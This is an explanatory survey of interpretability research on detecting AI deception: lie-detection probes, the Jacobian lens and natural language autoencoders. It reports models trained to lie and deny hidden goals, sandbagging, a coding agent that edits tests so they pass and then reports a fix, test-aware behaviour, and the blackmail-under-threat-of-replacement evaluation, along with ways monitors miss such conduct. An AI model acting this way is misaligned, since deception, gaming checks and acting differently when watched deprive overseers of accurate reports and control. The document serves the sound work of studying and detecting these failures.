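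Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on simple facts and added questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly. They labelled each answer by whether it was correct, so following instructions no longer correlated with telling the truth. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data so that the probe would pass them, but the result with characters is better evidence. The probe detects conflict with the assistant's usual beliefs, which is a form of falsehood. It would flag an actor's lines and could miss a misleading answer made of true statements.

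Other false cues probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 with both answers under the character's prompt. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found a direction that was active when models recognised deception in a text, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. When the researchers applied it to activations from models writing their own replies, the length of the reply strongly affected the readings. In one model, the prompt alone shifted them as much as the difference between honest and deceptive replies did.

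There is also evidence for a more general signal. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, also worked on two models from other families, and that the signal carried over to new prompt formats and other languages. Boxo and Yoo found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception in a single model by removing each one and searching again. Both results can be right if models share a broad signal spread over many directions. But the formats in *Rift* are templates for eliciting deception, such as role-play, so the result doesn't show whether the signal appears in lies nobody requested.

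### Lies that probes miss

Liars' Bench (2025), a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests detectors on models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, both Apollo's probe and an older method based on follow-up questions were near chance in many of its settings. But a model trained to give a false answer might have come to believe it or produce it by habit. In either case the model isn't lying, so a good lie detector shouldn't flag the answer.

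Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. One set of these models believes that the user is a woman. They choose feminine word endings when translating a sentence into French, and their written reasoning mentions the user's gender. But they deny having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The probes read activations from the models' answers but not from the reasoning.

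The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of deceptive replies the detector flags) and the share of honest replies it passes. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Follow-up questions, without activations | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from a misplaced threshold, which was set on ordinary chats. The AUROC of Apollo's probe fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still ranked many lies above honest replies.

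The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a normal model to hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe was still at chance, so it fails on this kind of lie even without training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop on the trained version seems to come from the training. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Nobody has tested whether that trend holds for trained lies.

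A probe for intent can also miss a model that justifies what it does. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compared such a model, the "Fanatic", with a "Liar". In the middle layers, where the probe worked best, the Fanatic's readings were close to those of an honest model. The probe caught the Fanatic when it processed rationalisations that someone else had written, but not when it produced its own, so the meaning of the text alone was not enough to hide it.

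Probes also detect deception less reliably when it involves no clear false statement. When *AgentDecept* added concealment and equivocation to falsification, recall at a false positive rate of 2% fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. An agent's long report can mislead by omission, and such omissions are hard to label and detect.

Training on a wider range of examples doesn't always make a lie detector generalize well. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and retrained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, rather than using probes. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on other lies hardly improved the detection of sandbagging. Detectors transferred best between settings that looked alike on the surface, such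 as two in which a model claims to lack an ability.

### Activations against transcripts

A probe is most useful if it catches lies that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for three families of models, with and without access to the models' internals. The *aletheia retrospective* describes the contest from the perspective of EleutherAI, an open research group whose team was among the leaders. The team's best detectors had mean AUROCs of 0.926 without access and 0.945 with it. The winning team scored about 0.95 and 0.97.

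Probes contributed little even to that small advantage. EleutherAI's detector relied on a small language model as a judge, and added the audited model's own yes-or-no assessment of its reply. It used a linear probe only for transcripts with tool use in which the judge had found no claims to check. The organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644. Each of the five linear probes the team later examined scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

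A judge model can detect lies better than chance even when the reply itself gives no clue. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave every question the same reply: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie only for the first 60. Three judge models still separated the groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have relied on whether they could answer the question themselves, since this predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82. Much apparent lie detection may therefore be fact-checking, which will help less when the audited model can answer questions that the judge can't.

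Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, make the best case so far for using activations to detect lying. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model says something it believes is false. To make the labels reliable, they mostly used replies that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Their probes read six layers and many tokens at once, and the largest is a small transformer.

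To monitor an agent, researchers inserted a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "Yes" and "No". The agents had ordinary tasks, and some were also told to carry out a hidden one. In one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. In another set, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference is clearer at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on a large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than the strongest outside monitor. The probes also cost far less to run.

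The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the agent's activations could reflect its system prompt, which the monitors did not have. The probes may therefore have partly detected the instruction to carry out the hidden task.

The same group also tested the probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, most of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. The same denial was therefore a lie from one model and true from another, and a reader could not tell which from the transcript alone. The probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid the user's gender.

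The detectors did poorly on a model trained to fail at mathematics on purpose, with an AUROC of 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have represented the goal until something brought it up.

This is a large improvement on the results from June, and it shows that a model's internal state can reveal a lie that its words do not. But a probe may not be necessary, because comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to the inserted question, without reading its activations, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

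### The labelling problem

None of these results shows that a probe detects strategic deception. To test that, researchers would need replies they know are strategically deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples don't exist yet, for three reasons.

Some behaviour misleads people without any plan to do so. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the audience believes. Few tests do this.

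Role-play is another difficulty, because a model may deceive a fictional character without trying to deceive anyone real. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the agent, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a scene. When the researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Apollo's insider-trading test has the same weakness, since the model plays a character called Alpha and may be trying to deceive only Alpha's fictional boss.

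A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, it usually kept to that identity even under questioning. This claim contradicts what it says elsewhere, but it may be sincere in that conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to promote a fictional company to paying customers and deny doing so. For paying customers, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false positive rate of 2%. For free users, with whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. Either the probe missed these lies, or the model had no such goal with free users and was telling the truth.

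These doubts affect the labels in practice. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after a stronger model reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues checked a part of Liars' Bench that counts a model as lying if it answers a dangerous question wrongly under pressure. For 34% of the supposed lies, their reviewing model disagreed with the answer marked as correct, so some of those lies may have been correct answers.

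The most practical response is to detect statements the model believes are false, rather than intent to deceive, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do. A deceiver often has to make such statements, and an overseer can ask questions that force it to either falsely deny the deception or confess. Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but note that it has the same problems with role-play and changing beliefs. It also misses deception by omission unless someone asks the right question.

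Another option is to label examples using the model's written reasoning, where current models often state a plan to deceive. These examples are clear, but they cover only deception that the model writes down. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the lie. A probe tested only on such examples might fail on a model that plans to deceive without writing it down.

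Smith and colleagues think it is more promising to study agents at work, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If a coding agent edits a test so that its program passes, then reports that it fixed the bug, the edit is evidence that it knew the bug was still there. Even then, the agent may have learned a habit that was rewarded in training, without intending to mislead anyone.

Probes trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently check, and an overseer would want evidence before halting a model based on a probe's output alone.

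How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". For the weak hope, a probe that detects disobedience or general misbehaviour may still be useful. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. The newer probes perform much better on the same models, but they have been tested mainly on lies that researchers requested or trained models to tell. Training can also produce models whose activations no longer trigger a probe, a risk that *Avoiding AI Deception* raises. An alarm may therefore justify an investigation, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model is honest.

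## Concepts the model is ready to put into words: the Jacobian lens

A deception probe can detect only what its designers thought to label. In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs no labelled examples and gives its results as words. It takes an activation and ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how much the activation tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

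### From a small change to a list of words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which is based on how small changes at a middle layer affect the last layer. If we slightly raise one number in a token's middle-layer activation and run the remaining layers, the numbers in the last layer shift a little at that token and, because attention copies information forward, at later tokens too. As long as the change is small, the shift is proportional to it. The Jacobian matrix is the table of ratios of shift to change, with one ratio for each pair of a number in the activation and a number in the last layer.

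Ratios from a single text depend on what that text does with a concept. If the text asks about capitals, strengthening the pattern for France may mostly promote "Paris", and if it asks about languages, "French". The researchers wanted the words that a pattern promotes in general. They therefore averaged the ratios over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and within each text over every token t and every token t′ at or after it:

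J_ℓ = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer for token t′, and the fraction is the matrix of partial derivatives of h_final,t′ with respect to h_ℓ,t. The lens uses one matrix per layer, and that matrix is the same for any text.

To read an activation h, the researchers let this matrix stand in for all the remaining layers:

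lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h ) )

The other parts are the model's own last steps. Norm rescales the numbers, W_U turns them into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose activations had two numbers and the vocabulary had three words. In one text, raising the first number by 0.01 raises the second number in the last layer by 0.006, and in another text by 0.002. The ratios are 0.6 and 0.2, or 0.4 on average. Otherwise each number carries over unchanged. The lens then turns the activation (2, 0.5) into (2, 0.4 × 2 + 0.5) = (2, 1.3). Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are:

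| Word | Its row in W_U | Score without J | Score with J |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 2.24 |
| wall | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| nine | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.3 | −0.82 |

Softmax gives "orange" 55%, "wall" 43% and "nine" 3%. Multiplying the row for "orange" by the matrix gives (0.92, 0.8), and the dot product of this with the original activation is again 2.24. The lens therefore provides one direction per token at each layer, which can be used for detection or steering.

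The column without J shows the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to a middle-layer activation. It works well near the end of the model but less well in earlier layers, where the numbers are arranged differently. In the example, it ranks "wall" first. Another older method, the tuned lens, also fits a correction for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

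The difference showed on a question that required the model to identify Mars and then name its colour. The researchers number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate word, the J-lens recovered that word most reliably on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but this matters little if the aim is to find out what comes before the prediction.

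### "Orange" in a sentence about a painting

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence that had nothing to do with fruit, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the lens at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". In some middle layers, the lens gave "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the last few layers, the lens instead gave "edly", the token the model was about to write.

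When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers, and "seven" later still.

However, a concept can appear in the lens because the prompt mentions it, so its presence does not show that the model is following an instruction. Naming a concept somewhere in the prompt put it at the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it raised that rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it at the top about as often as merely mentioning it did. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task was much more effective at keeping it out. When the prompt did not mention the concept, it almost never appeared. Anyone who finds an alarming word in the lens should therefore first check whether the word is in the text.

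### Swapping France for China

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, the researchers swapped words inside the activation. They measured how much of each word's direction the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" this way while the model processed the question about webs changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, the swap made the new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

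Swapping the hidden word, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8". This is evidence that the first swap changed a hidden step, rather than changing the answer directly through any trace of "8" in the direction for "spider". If the swap had worked only through such a trace, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A single swap can also change several kinds of answer. After the researchers swapped France for China, the model completed "the capital of France is" with Beijing, and gave the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the model's answer for the currency changed to the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit would have changed at most one of these answers.

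France and China are a favourable case. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each and 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 swaps. The right new answer came first in 76 of them (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded. Month swaps succeeded some of the time, animal swaps rarely did, and none of the 48 number-word swaps did. In most failures the model kept its original answer, although the new one often appeared further down its ranking.

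Swaps failed mostly where the original word had only a weak reading, and number words had the weakest readings. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens reads, or it may represent them along directions other than the lens's directions for number words. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The swaps above use the lens's own directions, so they don't show how much of a concept those directions capture. To measure this, the researchers built a direction for each concept without using the lens. They took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept direction into two parts, the closest combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, which is measured in squared length,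 so it was about a quarter as long as the whole direction.

They scaled both parts to the same size and tested them on a task where the model has to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the lens part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder and 88% for swapping the lens's own directions.

Some of this gap follows from how the lens works, since it picks out directions by their effect on the model's output. The same comparison for hidden steps in reasoning is better evidence, because the hidden word never appears in the output. In that comparison, the lens part held 10% to 15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the final answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers held the lens readings for the hidden concept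 at their normal values, so the remainder seems to affect the answer mainly by changing the lens part in later layers. These tests don't show what else most of the variance is for.

The researchers also compared the lens with a method that doesn't depend on it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The researchers then altered each value by adding the difference between average activations for two numbers. Changing the 21 affected the answer around layer 71, changing the 42 around layer 79, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. The lens had shown each number at these same depths.

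On the same sum in Sonnet 4.5, though, swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The model must use both numbers to get 21, so it seems to do the addition in a part of its activations that the lens doesn't capture.

### About 25 words at a time

The lens gives readable lists only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Below layer 38, its scores look close to random and the top word changes from one token to the next. Between these layers, the same word tends to stay near the top over several neighbouring tokens. Above layer 92, the lens mostly predicts the next token. The lower boundary is probably not just a fault of the lens, because blended country names also settled on one country around layer 38 when measured without the lens.

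To count the active words, the researchers rebuilt activations from lens directions, adding one direction at a time and stopping when the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. They typically found about 25 active words. Together, these directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

Several of the 25 directions can reflect a single idea. After the model read only the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers then gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read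 the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The lens was evidently showing the category through its members. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared after one colour.

Hidden tasks can also compete for limited capacity. When the model had to keep two subjects in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When it had to keep one subject in mind and do a calculation, the subject and the answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with the 29% expected by chance. The answer also appeared somewhere in the copied sentence in only 72% of trials, down from 95%.

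Comparing the lens with a sparse autoencoder of a million features gives a rough estimate of the lens's coverage. For each feature, the researchers checked whether its direction pointed mainly at a few words in the lens or was spread thinly over the vocabulary. After they excluded features that trigger the next token, at most about 15% of the autoencoder's features pointed at a few words, even at the best layer. The other features tended to track things like the loop variable in a program or the first digit of a page range in a citation. The lens leaves out most features, but many of the missing ones are of little interest to an overseer. The 15% is a share of this autoencoder's features, which themselves miss some of the concepts the model represents.

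### A character count the lens never lists

Some of what the lens misses plainly affects the output. Many texts have lines of a fixed width, and to continue one the model has to know roughly how many characters the current line already contains. Claude does this well. The researchers gave it such passages with three different tasks, and in each case also swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

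| Task | Numbers in the lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks at about the right place | No change |
| Say how long the line is | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

Eleven passages showed the same pattern. The model represents the count in some form in all three tasks, but the count becomes readable as a number only when the model has to state it or use it in a further step. Someone monitoring the first task with the lens would find no sign that the model was counting.

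Similarly, when a passage called for an adjective next, the model supplied one without the word "adjective" appearing in the lens. "Adjective" did appear when the researchers asked the model which part of speech came next.

Conversely, the lens can list a word that the model doesn't use for the task at hand. On passages written in Spanish, the lens listed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the language as French and give Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But the model kept writing fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage.

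The researchers explain both results by distinguishing flexible work from automatic work. A concept has to pass through the words the lens reads when the model needs to report it or combine it with an unusual request, but well-practised skills can run without those words. The researchers say they can't predict which kind of work a new task will involve. This matters for safety because a harmful behaviour that training rewarded often enough might become as automatic as breaking lines. The lens has detected goals planted in training and a model's suspicion that it was being tested, but its developers don't claim it would reveal every plan.

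Asking the model about a property can make that property appear in the lens's output, so an overseer could ask a question and then read the activations. But the line-wrapping results suggest that the question itself changes what the model represents in words. A reading taken after the question therefore shows that the model can work out the answer, but not that it was already using that answer.

### The comparison with a workspace in the brain

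The division between flexible and automatic work comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read from. Anthropic's researchers looked for something similar in Claude, starting from the fact that people can usually report what they are conscious of.

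They also looked for signs of broadcasting in the model's weights. In the middle of the band, the MLPs amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random directions. A few attention heads seemed to specialise in copying lens content from token to token. When the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model what it noticed, it named the concept 54% of the time. That fell to 9% after they disabled the 1% of heads that did most of this copying. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower the rate.

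In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, find the parallel convincing in many respects. They call the result a landmark because it gives researchers a version of the theory with a mechanism they can examine and test. They are most interested in the fact that the structure emerged in training, without anyone designing it. They also list differences. People can hold only three or four items in working memory, so 25 words looked like too many until the list experiments showed how few separate ideas those words represent. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, although it does read back what it has written. The theory also predicts brain cells dedicated to the workspace, whereas lens directions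 use the same numbers as everything else in the activation.

Another requirement is ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. Early drafts of Anthropic's paper had no evidence of it. The experiment with blended country names came later, partly in response to questions from the neuroscientists, who consider it a step towards demonstrating ignition.

A test they suggested produced a result that matters for reading activations, whether or not the theory is right. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. It was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for France in the later layers of the band made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it in the early layers hardly affected the model's answer when it was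 told to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different one. In the early layers, the direction that the lens reads as "France" was therefore helping the model avoid the word. The same word in the lens can mean different things at different layers, and a list that mixes layers hides this.

These findings don't settle whether Claude is conscious. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences, and compare only what information does in the system. Dehaene and Naccache hold that consciousness consists of such functions, and think Claude has many of the ingredients. They also note that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and no activity of its own between them. They expect critics to reply that findings about functions have no bearing on felt experience.

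### The lens on Qwen

Anthropic also asked an interpretability researcher outside the company for a public review. The reviewer's group built its own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts, since the original tests had shown that as few as ten were enough to beat the older lenses, and reproduced several of the experiments. A coding agent working from the paper wrote the program reasonably well. The group also built a rough lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

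The reviewer found the experiments on hidden steps the most persuasive, and considered a rival explanation for them. When a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general sense of Frenchness with a sense of "capital city", which together point to Paris, rather than identify France and then look up its capital. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In Claude, however, swapping the country worked better in the earlier part of the band. In Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts the group examined, so the rival explanation may be right for some questions in some models.

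The group also found that, on ambiguous text, the lens listed a few Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. For example, these tokens appeared for the line "the drummer boy marched in line" followed by a line break, which could be prose or verse. Shortly afterwards the lens listed "song" or "poem". When the researchers subtracted the directions for the Chinese tokens, the model more often continued ambiguous texts incorrectly. The result is preliminary, and subtracting a direction can simply damage a model. If it holds up, models may well represent the same thing when working in English, but the lens would not list it because no single English token expresses it.

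The reviewer thought the lens was useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them, because nobody had measured well how often its readings are misleading. Anthropic's researchers also say that at some positions the top words make no sense to them. They don't know whether these words reflect noise, concepts that no single token can name, or something meaningful that they failed to recognise.

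### Reading earlier layers

The lens recovers no concepts before layer 38. Early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that an averaged matrix cannot translate. The blended-country experiment suggests that the model itself changes at that depth, but it doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers.

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reads a single activation by passing it through all the model's remaining layers instead of replacing those layers with a matrix. It blocks attention to every other token, so the reading can depend only on that activation. It also reduces the effect of the last fifth of the layers, which would otherwise push the result towards the next token. The method needs no training or collection of texts.

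They tested it on 18 language models and 14 models that process images. On most of them, it beat the J-lens and other readouts on average at getting the target concept into the top ten words, and it generally found concepts at earlier layers. The gains were large on images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its average score over all layers was 54.7%, compared with 25.1% for Patchscopes, which moves an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue.

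So the lack of concepts in early J-lens readouts seems to be at least partly a limitation of the lens. But iLens can list concepts that the model has not yet retrieved, because the remaining layers still process the activation. Suppose an early activation encodes only that the text is about Michael Jordan. Later MLPs may retrieve his sport, and iLens would then list "basketball" even though the model had not retrieved it by that early layer. An early iLens reading therefore shows that the activation contains enough information for later layers to derive the concept, but the concept may not be there yet.

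### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens can show only "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. The lens also doesn't show how words relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell from the list alone what has eight of what.

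One partial remedy is to use several words for each concept. Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, which extended the lens to models that take images as well as text. They found that swaps generally had a stronger effect when they used more word directions to represent the concept. Because image tokens greatly outnumber text tokens, they also had to change the averaging to give image, text and formatting tokens equal weight as groups.

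Anthropic's researchers tried to give longer words directions of their own. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and calculated

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for word w and μ is the average over all the words. The matrix Σ describes how activations usually vary, and dividing by it in this way reduces the weight of patterns that vary a lot whatever the word. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

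This "template lens" read "blackmail" in full where the J-lens gave only "black". It worked about equally well on words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words grew longer. The researchers also asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and used the template lens's directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the activations. The answer changed from Russian to German, but they could not get this result using the directions for the first token of each name. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model for every word, and someone has to choose the words beforehand.

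Phrases are too numerous to list in advance, so the researchers trained a second model to propose them. Their "oracle lens" takes an activation from Haiku 4.5 and produces a set of short phrases. Training rewards sets of phrases whose directions add up to something close to the activation. On a program that removed entries from a dictionary while looping over it, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug more specifically than a single word could. On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the strongest patterns, so they still miss most of the activation. The method also requires training two extra models, which loses much of the J-lens's savings in compute.

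## Unspoken suspicion of a test: turning activations into sentences

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with real users, so developers want to know how often this happens. They usually have another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but that count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, the rate at which the models mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

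The newer model was better at spotting tests, but it would have seemed less aware of them if judged only by its remarks. The J-lens can show an unspoken suspicion of a test only as separate words. In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that describes an activation in a few short paragraphs.

### From an activation to a description and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two copies of the model they wanted to read. The first copy, the describing model, receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's list of numbers with the activation, and the model writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the rebuilding model, receives only the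 description. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and a learned linear step turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

Training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = average over activations h and descriptions z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is a description sampled from the describing model, and R(z) is the activation that the rebuilding model makes from it. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. The setup is like a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of active features.

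The rebuilding model learns by ordinary regression, and the describing model learns by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. Suppose the describing model writes three descriptions of one activation, and the copies rebuilt from them have squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average error is 0.3 and a lower error earns a higher reward, so training makes the first description more likely and the third less likely.

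Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the describing model has never received a middle-layer activation as an input and writes nonsense. The researchers cut off snippets of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They trained the describing model to produce these summaries from the activations, and the rebuilding model to do the reverse. This brought variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The gains followed the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further improvement of the same size took more steps.

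### Why an accurate copy can come from a false description

The loss doesn't reward text for being readable or true. The two models train together, so they could develop a private code in which, say, "apple" stands for an upcoming refusal. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while variance explained kept rising. The summaries give training a readable starting point, and a further penalty discourages the describing model's writing from drifting too far.

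To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then rebuilt the activations from the altered text. These changes should have broken a code that depended on particular words or their order. Variance explained was only slightly lower than with the original text, and the gap did not widen during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained much more, but that also removes information.

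These tests can't detect a code that depends on a description's meaning rather than its wording. Suppose the describing model wrote "this text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage on Korean court history, whether or not the king appeared. The rebuilding model would learn to produce the pattern for Korean court history from that sentence, and the copy would be accurate. The sentence would often be false, and a French translation of it would work just as well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

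### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Anthropic used an NLA in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. One safety test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after it learns that he is about to have it replaced and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined and never mentioned a test in its reasoning. But an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

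To calculate a rate from such readings, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and a transcript was flagged if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

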